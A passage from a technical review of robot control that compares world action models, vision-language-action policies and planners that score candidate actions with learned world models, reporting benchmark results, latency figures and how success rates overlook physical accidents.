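| Parallel network | 97.9 | 76.2 | 52.9 | 15.5 | 73.8 |
| Separate predictor | 98.2 | 74.7 | 47.2 | 15.1 | 67.5 |

Every design beat the policy without prediction in every column. The improvement in simulation was largest on long tasks, at 16.5 to 26.3 percentage points, compared with 5.5 to 8.6 on short ones. Success at putting bottles in a dustbin, for example, rose from 15% to between 46% and 57%. Most of this improvement disappeared in randomised scenes. Success on long tasks rose only from 6.6% to between 7.9% and 10.3%, and on short tasks three of the four designs did worse than the policy without prediction.

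Prediction should be most useful when the target moves, because a robot that reaches for an object's current position will arrive too late. Ma and colleagues tested this with DOMINO, a benchmark in which objects keep moving across the table. The best design failed more than five times in six. The improvement was larger on a real arm, where the parallel network doubled the success rate for picking up a moving tomato from 37.5% to 75.0%. The real-robot averages come from 160 trials per design, few enough that two equally good policies would differ by at least 11 points about one time in twenty. Chance could therefore explain the smallest improvement, but almost certainly not the largest.

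The LIBERO-Plus improvement also has more than one cause. The parallel network gives the policy additional parameters and a second description of the current image, which might help even without prediction. To test this, Ma and colleagues trained the same network without the prediction task, and it scored 73.6%. It scored 74.0% when trained to reproduce features of the current image, and 76.2% when trained to predict future features. Only about half of the 4.4-point improvement therefore came from learning about the future.

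### When prediction makes a policy worse

Ma and colleagues also added the four designs to π0.5, a VLA already trained on a large and varied collection of robot data. On RoboTwin, π0.5 alone scored 69.1% in clean scenes and 46.4% in randomised ones. The training-only design lowered these scores to 63.6% and 41.0%, and lowered the score on long tasks in clean scenes by more than ten points. Extra tokens made almost no difference. The parallel network raised the scores to 71.3% and 49.7%, and the separate predictor raised them to 71.7% and 48.5%.

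A plausible explanation is that the training-only design changes the image features that π0.5's existing skills depend on. When Ma and colleagues cut the weight of the prediction task to a tenth, the loss in clean scenes shrank to 1.3 points. The parallel network and the separate predictor do most of their predicting in new parameters, so they change the old ones less. Ma and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference to π0.5's earlier training, because π0.5 also differs from their first policy in size, vision encoder and action expert.

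Prediction can also lower success rates when demonstrations are scarce. With a quarter of the LIBERO demonstrations, the policy without prediction scored 84.9% and the one with extra tokens scored 70.1%. On the ten tasks where the robot can tell what to do only from the instruction, extra tokens lowered success from 77.6% to 28.8%. Using fewer tokens helped, but the policy without prediction still scored much higher.

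### WAMs compared with VLAs

Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret because their developers trained them on different data. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared several VLAs and WAMs in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (2026). They used LIBERO-Plus and RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, their own version of RoboTwin with the same seven kinds of change. The VLA π0.5 came first on LIBERO-Plus with 85.7%, ahead of the WAM Cosmos-Policy with 82.2%. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, the WAM LingBot-VA came first with 74.2%, and π0.5 scored 58.6%.

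LingBot-VA's lead over π0.5 is weak evidence of robustness because most of it was already present under ordinary test conditions. On the ordinary RoboTwin tasks, LingBot-VA scored 92.1% and π0.5 scored 78.4%, a gap of 13.7 points, which grew only to 15.6 when conditions changed. On LIBERO, the changes lowered Cosmos-Policy's score by 16.3 points and π0.5's by only 11.2. LingBot-VA still performed well under changes in noise, lighting and clutter, but its success rate fell to 28.9% with a different camera position.

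The training data differ in kind as well as amount. π0.5 learned from data from many robots, about 400 hours of mobile manipulation, and web images with questions and captions. Cosmos-Policy's developers skipped general robot training and adapted a video generator directly to demonstrations of the test tasks. LingBot-VA was trained on about 16,000 hours of robot data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining on video can replace some of the varied robot data that a VLA needs. The scores fit this conclusion, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare a WAM and a VLA with the same training data.

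The software implementation can affect a policy's score as much as its design does. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, scored 53.6% on LIBERO-Plus in an earlier evaluation, but 69.4% when Zhang and colleagues ran it using a different implementation.

The WAMs were also slower than π0.5, which took 63 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions. The fastest WAM took 300 milliseconds. LingBot-VA took 480 milliseconds in its setting for real robots and 5.2 seconds in its setting for RoboTwin. Long delays matter more on a real robot than in a simulator, which can pause while the model computes.

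### Does the robot have to predict while it runs?

The delay comes mainly from generating future images, so skipping that step after training would help. Yuan and colleagues designed Fast-WAM to test this. During training, the network learns to predict video, but the action expert can't read the tokens that represent the future. Developers can therefore remove those tokens at run time without changing the action expert's input. They compared this design with two that generate the future at run time and one trained without video prediction. The figures are success rates in percent.

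| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM: video prediction in training only | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Generates video and actions together | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Generates video first, then actions | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| No video prediction at all | 83.8 | 93.5 |

The first three versions perform similarly, and the last does clearly worse. In a real towel-folding task, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Fast-WAM needed 190 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 810 for the version that generates the video first. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may help mainly by improving what the network learns in training. However, some tasks showed large differences that are not visible in the averages. In clean scenes, Fast-WAM opened a microwave in 62% of attempts, while the version that generates video and actions together did so in 3%.

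These tests covered only familiar conditions. Even RoboTwin's randomised scenes were familiar, because most of the training demonstrations came from scenes like them. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, retrained Fast-WAM and the version that generates video and actions together, and tested both under less familiar conditions:

| Test | Future generated at run time | No future at run time |
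|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar conditions | 97.8 | 96.9 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.7 | 53.8 |
| LIBERO, 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0 | 88.5 |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| New tasks, seen only in video | 69.9 | 5.9 |

The result in the first row is consistent with Yuan and colleagues, but the results in the other rows favour generating the future at run time. For the last two rows, Zhou and colleagues withheld one of LIBERO's four sets of tasks, trained on the other three, and repeated this for each set. For the final row, they also trained the video network on recordings of the withheld tasks that didn't include the actions.

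The 64-point gap in that row arises because the two designs connect their parts differently. The video network learns from the recordings how a new task should unfold. If the action expert can read the predicted future, it only has to infer which movements produce it, a skill it learned on the other tasks. In Fast-WAM, the action expert has no access to the part of the network that predicts the new task's future.

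OpenWAM also supports this explanation. Yu and colleagues adapted only the video generator to each of four new tasks and reused an inverse dynamics model without further training. The robot succeeded 84.0% of the time when the inverse dynamics model had also learned from actions outside the demonstrations, but 21.5% of the time when it had learned from demonstrations alone.

### One pass over pure noise

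A robot that benefits from predicting the future at run time might not need to complete the prediction. Zhou and colleagues took the version that generates the future and stopped the video network after the first of its ten steps, where its input for the future is still pure noise. The action expert used the features from this single pass for the rest of the chunk.

On LIBERO's spatial tasks, this beat the version that predicted no future at run time by 26 points under changed conditions and by 90 points on new tasks seen only in video. The other nine steps added at most 1.8 points in any test, and they slightly lowered success under changed conditions.

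The training loss may explain why a pass over noise is useful. At t = 1 the mixture is only noise, so it contains no information about the correct future. The output with the smallest expected squared error is the noise minus the average of all futures that could follow the observation and the instruction, so the network has to estimate that average. The action expert can read the estimate from the network's internal features. In the mug example, where 70% of people reached straight and 30% went around the glass, the average would be a blur of both movements.

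Zhou and colleagues built a model, Simple-WAM, that makes only this one pass and spends half of its video training on pure noise. It scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus and took 75 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 287 for the version that generates the whole future and 62 for Fast-WAM. They suggest that an unfamiliar camera view can introduce errors into a generated future, but not into noise, which contains no prediction. The noise seems to matter because the video generator learned to process it in pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with zeros, success on new spatial tasks seen in video fell from 97.2% to 9.8%.

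They ran these experiments on a generator with 5 billion parameters and no general robot training, and they leave open whether the results hold for larger or better-trained models. π0.5, which predicts no future images, scored 84.4% on LIBERO-Plus, higher than any WAM in their comparison. A VLA with enough varied data can therefore be more robust than a WAM with less. But π0.5 can't learn a new task from video without action labels, and it succeeded in only 9.4% of attempts at the withheld tasks.

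### One image, three seconds ahead

Another way to avoid the delay is to predict less often. *GlanceWAM* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts a single image about three seconds ahead. The model generates the image in the background and reuses it for about four action chunks, so the robot never waits for it. Each chunk takes 48 milliseconds.

On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, GlanceWAM's network scored 64.4% when it used video prediction only in training, and 71.5% when it could also read the predicted image. Reading features from more layers raised this to 72.2%. Predicting an image three seconds ahead worked better than predicting one 1.4 seconds ahead, which gave 66.3%, presumably because little changes in so short a time. As with Simple-WAM, a rough prediction was enough. One noise-removal step produced visibly less sharp images than ten but scored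 nearly as well (71.2% versus 71.5%).

When Wang and colleagues replaced the predicted image with zeros in the trained model, success fell to 61.6%. This shows that the policy uses the image, but not how much the image helps, because a policy that has learned to rely on an input will perform worse without it. The comparison with 64.4% is a better measure of how much the image helps.

On real robots, GlanceWAM succeeded in 79.2% of attempts across five tasks, π0.5 in 69.6% and Fast-WAM in 48.0%. Each policy learned from 50 demonstrations per task, and π0.5 had also been trained on robot data beforehand. π0.5 did better at picking up a 3 cm cube, succeeding in 72% of attempts compared with GlanceWAM's 58%. The cube takes up only one or two of the image's compressed patches, so GlanceWAM's prediction can't show exactly where to grip.

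These studies support predicting at run time when conditions are unfamiliar. Ma and colleagues' results also support this. Their training-only design, which like Fast-WAM drops the prediction at run time, averaged 36.3% on the two real tasks with moving objects, against 65.0% for the parallel network. Part of that gap may come from the parallel network's extra parameters. In familiar conditions, Fast-WAM performs almost as well without run-time prediction.

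### A destination is not a comparison

As with the imagine-then-act designs described earlier, these improvements are not evidence that a policy checks the consequences of its actions. Ma and colleagues use "world modelling" to mean predicting future images "under demonstration trajectories". Their parallel network can't read the action tokens, so it makes the same prediction whatever the robot is about to do. Simple-WAM's benefit comes from something close to an average future. Wang and colleagues describe GlanceWAM's image as independent of the action and as a destination for the robot.

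GlanceWAM's generator may even predict a bad outcome. If it predicted a glass lying on its side, the action expert would probably steer towards that outcome, because it learned to reach whatever image it receives. The model has no step that rejects a predicted future, and its training loss rewards accurate predictions of a spill as much as those of a clean grasp.

OpenWAM can generate the action first and then the video. This order brings the model closer to a check on consequences, because the video predicts the result of a particular action, but the model still needs a step that evaluates the video. Cosmos-Policy can go further and use predicted values for planning, and so can the systems that score several candidate actions before the robot moves.

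Such systems need a forward model that distinguishes between actions, and good control doesn't guarantee one. Yu and colleagues tested whether a forward model's prediction for an action could identify the true outcome among 16 outcomes from the same state. Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. A model trained only on demonstrations succeeded 21.1% of the time, and one that also learned from other actions succeeded 71.3%. This supports the earlier argument that a check on consequences needs data on actions that demonstrators don't take.

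### What success rates leave out about safety

All these benchmarks mainly measure whether the robot reached its goal. Suppose two policies each bring the mug in 95 out of 100 attempts. The first stops short in its five failures and never spills anything. The second knocks over the glass in all five failures and in 20 of its successes. Both have a success rate of 95%, even though the second caused 25 spills.

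Some of the recordings Zhang and colleagues discuss show harm. In one, π0.5 hits the hammer it should pick up, and in another it hits a block it should hand over. Both count as failures because the robot didn't finish the task. If it had hit the hammer and then finished, the attempt would have counted as a success.

There are also too few trials to rule out rare accidents, even if somebody counted them. If a policy has no accidents in n independent trials, its true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is 1.9% for the 160 real-robot trials per design and 0.03% for the roughly 10,000 simulated trials on LIBERO-Plus. At 0.03%, a robot that did 1,000 tasks a day would have an accident about every three days. The simulated scenes also contain no people, so trials in them can't measure how often a policy would hit one.

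Success rates can even count against a safe robot. Suppose a robot stops because it predicts that every available reach will tip the glass. The benchmark records a failure, just as it would if the robot had tipped the glass and dropped the mug. A developer who chose policies by success rate alone would have no reason to add the ability to stop, and might remove it if it sometimes stopped the robot unnecessarily.

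## Experiments on testing candidate actions before acting

A robot can use a world model to predict the outcomes of several actions and then execute only the one with the best predicted outcome. Some systems search for that action from scratch. Others take suggestions from a reactive policy and use a model to choose among them or correct them. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, adding a model to an existing policy usually raised its success rate, with gains ranging from less than one percentage point to about 17. It also made decisions slower, in one case by four seconds each.

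### One round of planning by hand

The planners described here use model-predictive control. To find a good sequence of actions, they use a search algorithm called the cross-entropy method, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, set out in detail. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Encode the current camera image and an image of the goal as lists of numbers, called features.
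2. Draw a batch of random action sequences from a normal distribution.
3. Roll out each sequence. The world model predicts the features after the first action, uses that prediction to predict the features after the second, and so on.
4. Score each sequence by the distance between its last predicted features and those of the goal.
5. Keep the best few sequences, compute their mean and spread, and draw a new batch from a distribution with that mean and spread. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times.
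6. Execute the first part of the final plan, take a new image and start again.

Suppose a robot has to push a block 20 cm to a target, and the table ends 2 cm beyond the target. A plan consists of two pushes, and the world model predicts that the block moves exactly as far as the robot pushes it. A plan's cost is the remaining distance to the target in centimetres, plus 50 if the block goes over the edge. The planner starts with a mean of 8 cm and a spread of 4 cm for each push, and draws six plans:

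| Plan | First push (cm) | Second push (cm) | Predicted position (cm) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 11 | 19 | 1 |
| D | 13 | 10 | 23 | 53 |
| E | 7 | 9 | 16 | 4 |
| F | 2 | 9 | 11 | 9 |

The three best plans are B, C and E. On average they push 9 cm and then another 9 cm, and the spread has shrunk to about 2 cm per push. The next batch will cluster around a final position of 18 cm, and about 7% of its plans will push the block off the table. Without the penalty of 50, plan D's total would be 3 and it would replace E. The average final position would move to 20.3 cm, closer to the target, but about 27% of the next batch would push the block off the table.

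After a few more rounds, the plan settles near two pushes of 10 cm. Suppose the real block slides a fifth further than the model predicts, so the first push moves it 12 cm. If the robot made the second push as planned, the block would travel to 24 cm and fall. But the robot looks again before the second push, finds the block 8 cm from the target, and plans two shorter pushes.

Maes and colleagues point out that the cross-entropy method may not find the best plan and struggles when it has to search many action dimensions. Averaging can also produce a bad plan. If half of the best reaches pass a glass on the left and half pass it on the right, their average goes straight through the glass. Further rounds usually settle on one side, but a planner with little time may stop before that happens.

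### V-JEPA 2-AC on two robot arms

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), which LeCun co-wrote while at Meta, describes a test of this method on real robot arms. The world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, consists of an encoder and a predictor. The encoder has 1 billion parameters and was pretrained on a large collection of videos, then frozen. It turns each camera image into a grid of features. The predictor, which has about 300 million parameters, predicts the features of the next image from those features, the position of the robot's hand and an action.

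The developers trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. They used no labels for the task or for whether an attempt had succeeded, and they kept the failed attempts, which are useful for training a world model.

The developers compared the planner with Octo, a VLA pretrained on more than a million robot recordings and then trained on the same collection of remote-control data. Both systems received an image of the goal instead of a verbal instruction. The developers ran ten trials per task in each of two labs that don't appear in the training data. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the two labs.

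| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move a cup while holding it | 15 | 75 |
| Move a box while holding it | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

The planner did clearly better on five of the seven tasks. But this doesn't show how much the consequence check contributed, because the two systems also differ in their vision encoders, training data and size. The developers didn't test stronger VLAs such as π0, which was already available. Oddly, V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed the box in 65% of trials but grasped it in only 25% of the separate grasping trials, although placing a box requires grasping it first. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the conditions of the two tests presumably differed.

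A second comparison kept the search method and changed the world model. The developers further trained Cosmos, a video generator with 7 billion parameters, to predict the results of robot actions. In one lab, the planner using Cosmos moved the hand to the right position in 80% of trials and grasped the box in 20%, but it never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC moved the hand to the right position in 100% of trials, grasped the box in 20% and the cup in 60%, and completed the pick-and-place task in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box.

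The Cosmos planner took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds on the same graphics card. Cosmos also considered only 800 candidates each time (80 in each of ten rounds), compared with 8,000 for V-JEPA 2-AC. Each candidate took 0.3 seconds with the video generator and 2 milliseconds with V-JEPA 2-AC. Part of the difference in success may therefore come from Cosmos's smaller search rather than from worse predictions.

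Both planners looked only one action ahead, and an action could move the hand by at most about 13 cm. This isn't far enough to work out that the robot must grasp a cup before it can carry it. For pick-and-place tasks, the developers therefore did the long-range planning themselves by supplying two intermediate goal images, one of the robot grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. The planner switched to the next image after a fixed number of actions.

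Observing again and replanning after each action made up for some poor predictions. In one example, the correct action was to move the hand 10 cm, but the planner gave its best score to a move of about 5 cm. A robot that moves half the distance and then replans still reaches the target, though the same error would be riskier beside a full glass. The model was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the developers tried several positions before finding one that worked for all the experiments.

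V-JEPA 2-AC meets all three parts of the definition of a consequence check, but its score measures only the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal image. If the goal image shows an upright glass and the model predicts that an action will tip it, the distance increases. The size of the increase depends on how differently the encoder represents the two scenes, not on how bad a spill would be.

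### Smaller models, faster plans

Most of the 16 seconds goes into predicting large grids of features. V-JEPA 2-AC represents each image with about 360,000 numbers, while LeWorldModel, by Maes and colleagues, uses 192. LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours.

In training, such a compact model could learn to give every image the same features, which would make the next features trivial to predict but useless. Earlier models avoided this by freezing a pretrained encoder or by balancing many training objectives. LeWorldModel adds to the prediction error a single term that keeps the features spread out by pushing them towards a normal distribution.

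LeWorldModel chooses a plan by evaluating up to 300 candidates in each of up to 30 rounds. Each candidate covers 25 time steps, in five blocks of five. The search takes less than a second and is up to 48 times faster than search with a planner built on a large pretrained encoder. In simulation, LeWorldModel outperformed the slower planner at pushing a T-shaped block and moving a two-joint arm, but did slightly worse at picking up a cube and worse at a simple navigation task. Images reconstructed from its features show the layout of a scene but lose details such as the angle of the robot's hand, so a planner could miss a consequence that depends on that angle.

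The speed also depends on infrequent observation, since LeWorldModel executes all 25 time steps of a plan before it takes in a new observation. In the block example, it would make the second push without checking where the first one left the block. The goals in these tests were at most 25 steps away in the recorded data, and Maes and colleagues list short horizons among the method's limitations.

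*AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, mentions later extensions of this line of work, including planners that work at several levels of detail, planners whose features are mostly zero, and planners that update their world model while planning. LeWAM, described earlier, also belongs to this family.

### Policies that propose and models that judge

A search that starts from scratch spends much of its time on actions that no sensible policy would take. Chahe and Zhou (2026), in *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation*, describe PiJEPA, which starts its search from a policy's suggestions. The policy, Octo, first proposes four short paths for a mobile robot. Their mean and spread define the first batch of 32 candidates, and a world model scores each candidate by how close it would bring the robot to the view in a goal image. The search runs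 for four rounds, using a method related to the cross-entropy method that gives better candidates more weight in the average.

*Cosmos Policy* (2026) describes a world-action model from NVIDIA and Stanford that can run as a direct policy or in a planning mode. In planning mode, the policy proposes eight action chunks, each two seconds long. For each chunk, a second version of the network makes three predictions of the resulting camera images and, from each prediction, five estimates of how well the task will turn out, for a total of 15 estimates. The system checks whether most of a chunk's estimates indicate success or failure, averages those in the majority, and executes the chunk with the highest average.

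*τ0-WM*, by Zhou, Chen and colleagues, uses the world model only when the policy's confidence appears low, to save time. The policy proposes four action chunks. The system adds noise to each and measures how well the policy can remove it, which indicates how typical the chunk is of what the policy has learned. If the most typical chunk scores above a threshold, the robot executes it. Otherwise, a video simulator predicts the outcome and task progress for all four, and the policy produces a new chunk that aims for the best predicted outcome.

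In *ω-EVA*, by Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), the policy makes a single proposal, and a world model predicts the image features that would follow from it. Another network, the refiner, takes the current scene, the predicted features and the proposal, and outputs a revised proposal.

The table compares each system with the same policy run without the check. The delay is the time needed to produce one action chunk or path.

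| System | Candidates | Judge | Result without and with the check | Delay without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiJEPA | 32 in each of 4 rounds | Distance to the goal image | Final position error 3.02 m and 2.88 m | 2.13 s and 2.48 s |
| Cosmos Policy | 8 | Predicted value of the outcome | 12.5 points more of the task completed | 0.95 s and 4.9 s |
| τ0-WM | 4 | Typicality, then predicted progress | Success 43% and 60% | 0.22 s; not given with the check |
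| ω-EVA | 1 | No explicit score | Success 97.9% and 98.6% on LIBERO | Not given |

The improvement for Cosmos Policy comes from the two hardest of its four real-robot tasks, putting candies in a bowl and putting a candy in a ziploc bag, with deliberately difficult starting positions. The planning mode didn't work well when trained only on demonstrations, because almost all of them were successful. For example, the original model failed to predict that the robot would lose its grip on the bag's slider. The developers then trained the judge on 648 recorded attempts by several policies, including failures, and its predictions improved. This is direct evidence that a check needs data on failures, as argued earlier.

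The developers also tried a judge that estimated each action's value without predicting the resulting images. It performed worse, which they attribute to the small amount of data. Both versions count as checks under the definition used here, so the comparison suggests that explicitly predicting the outcome can make a check more accurate.

For τ0-WM, about 7 of the 17 points came from picking the most typical chunk, which involves no estimate of consequences. The simulator added the other 10. Each of the two tasks had only 20 trials, so the simulator added four successes in 40 trials, which could well be chance.

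The simulator also scores each candidate by the highest progress predicted at any moment, not the progress at the end. A chunk that puts a pen in the box and then knocks the box over would keep the score it had before the box fell. The robot then executes a new chunk that the policy generates afterwards, rather than the winning candidate, and the simulator never tests this new chunk.

If each of the four candidates were a complete attempt with an independent 43% chance of success, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore reach 89%, compared with 60% for τ0-WM. The real limit is lower because candidates from the same policy tend to fail for the same reasons. *Beyond Visual Quality* found that better alternatives existed in relatively few decisions.

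ω-EVA improved its policy by 0.9 points on LIBERO-Plus when it had trained only on ordinary LIBERO, by 2.2 points when it had trained on LIBERO-Plus, and by 1.4 points on RoboTwin. Some of this may come from how Sun and colleagues report results, since they evaluated several versions of each network and gave the best score. They also trained a refiner without the predicted features. It scored 97.2% on LIBERO, below the 97.9% of the unrefined policy, so the extra network alone doesn't explain the improvement.

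Whether ω-EVA checks consequences is less clear. It predicts the result of a specific action and can change that action in response, but its refiner learned only to bring proposals closer to what demonstrators did. Nothing in its training marks an outcome as good or bad, so on the strict definition it lacks the second part, judging the outcome. PiJEPA and Cosmos Policy have all three parts. τ0-WM also has them when it calls the simulator, except that the final chunk is not tested.

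PiJEPA's results are weaker than they may look, because Chahe and Zhou compared its paths with recorded ones instead of running it on a robot, so a different but equally good route would count as an error. Choosing the best of Octo's four original paths, without further search, gave a final error of 2.87 m, so scoring the paths seems to have reduced the error more than searching did. With a different vision encoder, the full system reduced the error only from 3.19 m to 3.12 m.

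A search that didn't start from the policy's suggestions ended 3.29 m off, further than the policy alone. Chahe and Zhou take this as evidence that a planner needs a good starting point. However, their search started in the middle of a range from −1 to 1 with a spread of only 0.05, so it couldn't move far from there in four rounds. A planner with a wider initial spread might have done better.

In one failure, Octo was instructed to follow "the building" when several were in view, and it headed for the wrong one. The world model didn't help because it predicted nearly the same future for every candidate action, so the judge had no basis for ranking them.

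None of these four systems has the option of doing nothing. Cosmos Policy executes the best of its eight chunks even if it predicts that all eight will fail. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about checks that protect people or property.

### Judging consequences during training

Developers can also use predicted consequences only during training. Maes and colleagues mention a line of work in which a policy is trained inside a world model and then runs without it. The deployed robot reacts as fast as one running any other reactive policy.

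*HaWMPO* (2026) applies this to VLAs. Its world model is a video generator with 5 billion parameters that takes in five images and a chunk of eight actions, and predicts the next eight images. The VLA takes in the current image and the instruction and outputs a chunk, the world model generates what the camera would see, and the VLA uses the generated images to choose its next chunk. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the VLA, while the world model stays fixed. Because this practice takes place in generated video, the VLA can practise putting headphones on a stand without the risk of dropping real ones.

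The alternative is to let the robot make real attempts. RECAP, described at the start, achieved its large gains this way without checking consequences at run time, though it also needed expert corrections.

Cosmos Policy offers a rough comparison within one system. Without planning, it succeeded in 67.1% of attempts on RoboCasa, the set of simulated kitchen tasks. The developers then removed parts of its training one after another:

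| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full training | 67.1% |
| Without examples for the value function | 66.6% |
| Also without examples for the world model | 64.0% |
| Also without predicting values alongside actions | 62.5% |
| Also without predicting future images and robot positions (actions only) | 44.4% |

Training the robot to predict and evaluate outcomes added 22.7 points in total, even though it discarded those predictions when it ran. Almost all of the gain came from predicting what would happen rather than estimating how good it would be. The 12.5 points from the planning mode aren't directly comparable, because they come from other tasks and measure partial completion. Still, the two results suggest that a developer who can do only one should choose the training.

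The lack of a run-time check matters when conditions change after training. If someone puts a laptop next to the target in the block example, a planner needs only a new penalty for hitting it, while a trained policy needs more practice unless its training included laptops or similar obstacles. Errors in the world model also become harder to correct, because a policy that practised inside a faulty model has already learned to exploit its errors, whereas a planner's developers can replace the model.

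### Reasoning about outcomes in words

A language model can reason about an action before a VLA carries it out. Since version 1.5, released in 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics VLA has been able to write out its reasoning before it moves. By the definition used here, "I will go around the glass and then grip the mug" is only a plan, while "A straight reach would tip the glass, so I will go around" is a check if the robot would otherwise have reached straight.

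A vision-language-action model (VLA) that writes out its steps before acting may succeed more often only because the text breaks a long task into familiar pieces, so a higher success rate doesn't show that it uses the outcomes it predicts. A better test is to change only the predicted outcome in the text, for example from "would tip the glass" to "would miss the glass", and see whether the robot changes its reach. If it doesn't, the VLA isn't using the prediction.

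A language model can predict some consequences better than others. It may predict from its training text that mixing bleach and vinegar gives off toxic gas, which the robot-arm videos used to train a world model probably don't show. But it would have difficulty predicting whether a hand will clear a glass by 5 mm or hit it, because that depends on exact positions and movements. The words usually describe a whole step, such as "pick up the mug", which the VLA could carry out in many ways.

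### Tasks that leave no time for a check

The delays are easy to tolerate when the scene does not change. A cup on a table stays where it is while V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds to plan each action. A pick-and-place attempt of 18 actions therefore takes about five minutes of planning. With the Cosmos video generator as the world model, it would take 72 minutes.

Cosmos Policy's planning mode also makes the robot pause for longer. In a task that takes 44 seconds excluding pauses and requires 22 action chunks, the robot waits about 108 seconds in total, compared with 21 seconds without planning. Planning uses eight high-end processors in parallel, one for each candidate. The developers say the delay makes the method hard to use with moving objects or walking robots.

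An object rolling at half a metre per second travels about 2.5 metres in the 4.9 seconds that Cosmos Policy takes to choose an action chunk. A glass that slips off a 75 cm table hits the floor in 0.4 seconds. PiJEPA's planning stage alone takes 0.35 seconds, so a robot that started planning as the glass slipped would have almost no time left to move. A walking robot can't safely stop mid-step to compare its options.

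These delays come from large learned models and wide searches, but a check can be faster. The self-driving planner in *SAFER* replans ten times a second. A planner can also work on the next decision while the robot carries out the current one, but it has to predict where the robot will be when the plan is ready. If something unexpected happens in the meantime, the plan starts from the wrong place.

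τ0-WM saves time on average by checking actions only at difficult moments. But it decides when to check by how typical an action is of its training data, and a typical action can still be dangerous. Reaching straight for the mug is the most common reach in the demonstrations, so the robot would probably skip the check even when a full glass is in the way.

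## Tests of whether the predictions are correct

A consequence check can reject a bad action only if its world model predicts that the action will go wrong. To test the predictions, researchers record a real robot's camera images and actions. They give the world model the first image and the actions, and compare the images it predicts with the recorded ones. The recordings have to include failures, because otherwise a model that always predicts success would look accurate.

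### Comparing predictions with recordings

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind. The benchmark contains 335 recordings, almost ten hours in total, of human hands and two kinds of two-armed robot. The tasks are picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water, and opening or closing drawers. Most recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts, about 40% of which fail. The VLA π0.5 controlled the robot in 60 recordings, and a person did in the rest.

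The benchmark has three main scores, each from 0 to 100. For the outcome score, a language model checks the final predicted image of each attempt against statements that were true of the real scene, such as which plate an orange is on. The position score measures how closely the predicted arms and objects follow their real paths, and the appearance score measures how closely they resemble the real images. The overall score is the average of the three.

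Duan and colleagues tested seven world models, two of them only on human hands. These are the results for the other five on the AgiBot G2 robot, after further training on about 30 hours of recordings from that robot:

| Model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, full recording | Overall, first 30 s | Overall, full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
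| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 35.0 |

An outcome score of 53 doesn't mean the model predicted 53% of the attempts correctly. In the fruit task, the statements cover every clearly visible fruit, so a model also gets credit for fruit that nobody touched. GE-Sim 2.0's lead may be partly due to its developers having pretrained it on an earlier AgiBot robot. On the other robot, its lead over the second-best model shrank from about 20 points to about 7. AgiBot staff also co-wrote the benchmark, but human judges agreed with its scores in 88% to 93% of comparisons.

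Predicting a full recording is harder than checking the consequences of a robot's next movement. For a full recording, the model receives one real image and then predicts two minutes of video from its own earlier predictions, so its errors accumulate. A robot checking its next movement starts from a new image and predicts only a few seconds ahead. Over the first ten seconds, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 86.1 overall.

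The source of the actions matters too. Cosmos 3's outcome score was only 34.3 when π0.5 chose the actions, although those recordings were mostly short. The recordings also left out the drawer task, so the comparison with 53.1 is rough. *WoVR+* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a drop, which is that an exploring policy produces actions that are rare in demonstrations. A test on demonstrated actions alone will therefore miss the model's errors about those rare actions.

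### Accurate arms, inaccurate objects

In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 had a position score of 89.4 for the robot's arms but only 45.4 for the objects they handled. IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1, and every other model showed the same pattern. This is expected because the actions largely determine where the arm goes, while the object's movement depends on contact, friction and weight, which the model has to learn.

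For checking an action's consequences, the predicted outcome for the object usually matters more than the predicted motion of the arm. In one example from Duan and colleagues, the predicted arm followed the real one closely, but in the video a drawer stayed open that the real robot had closed. In another, the real gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the model predicted a successful grasp.

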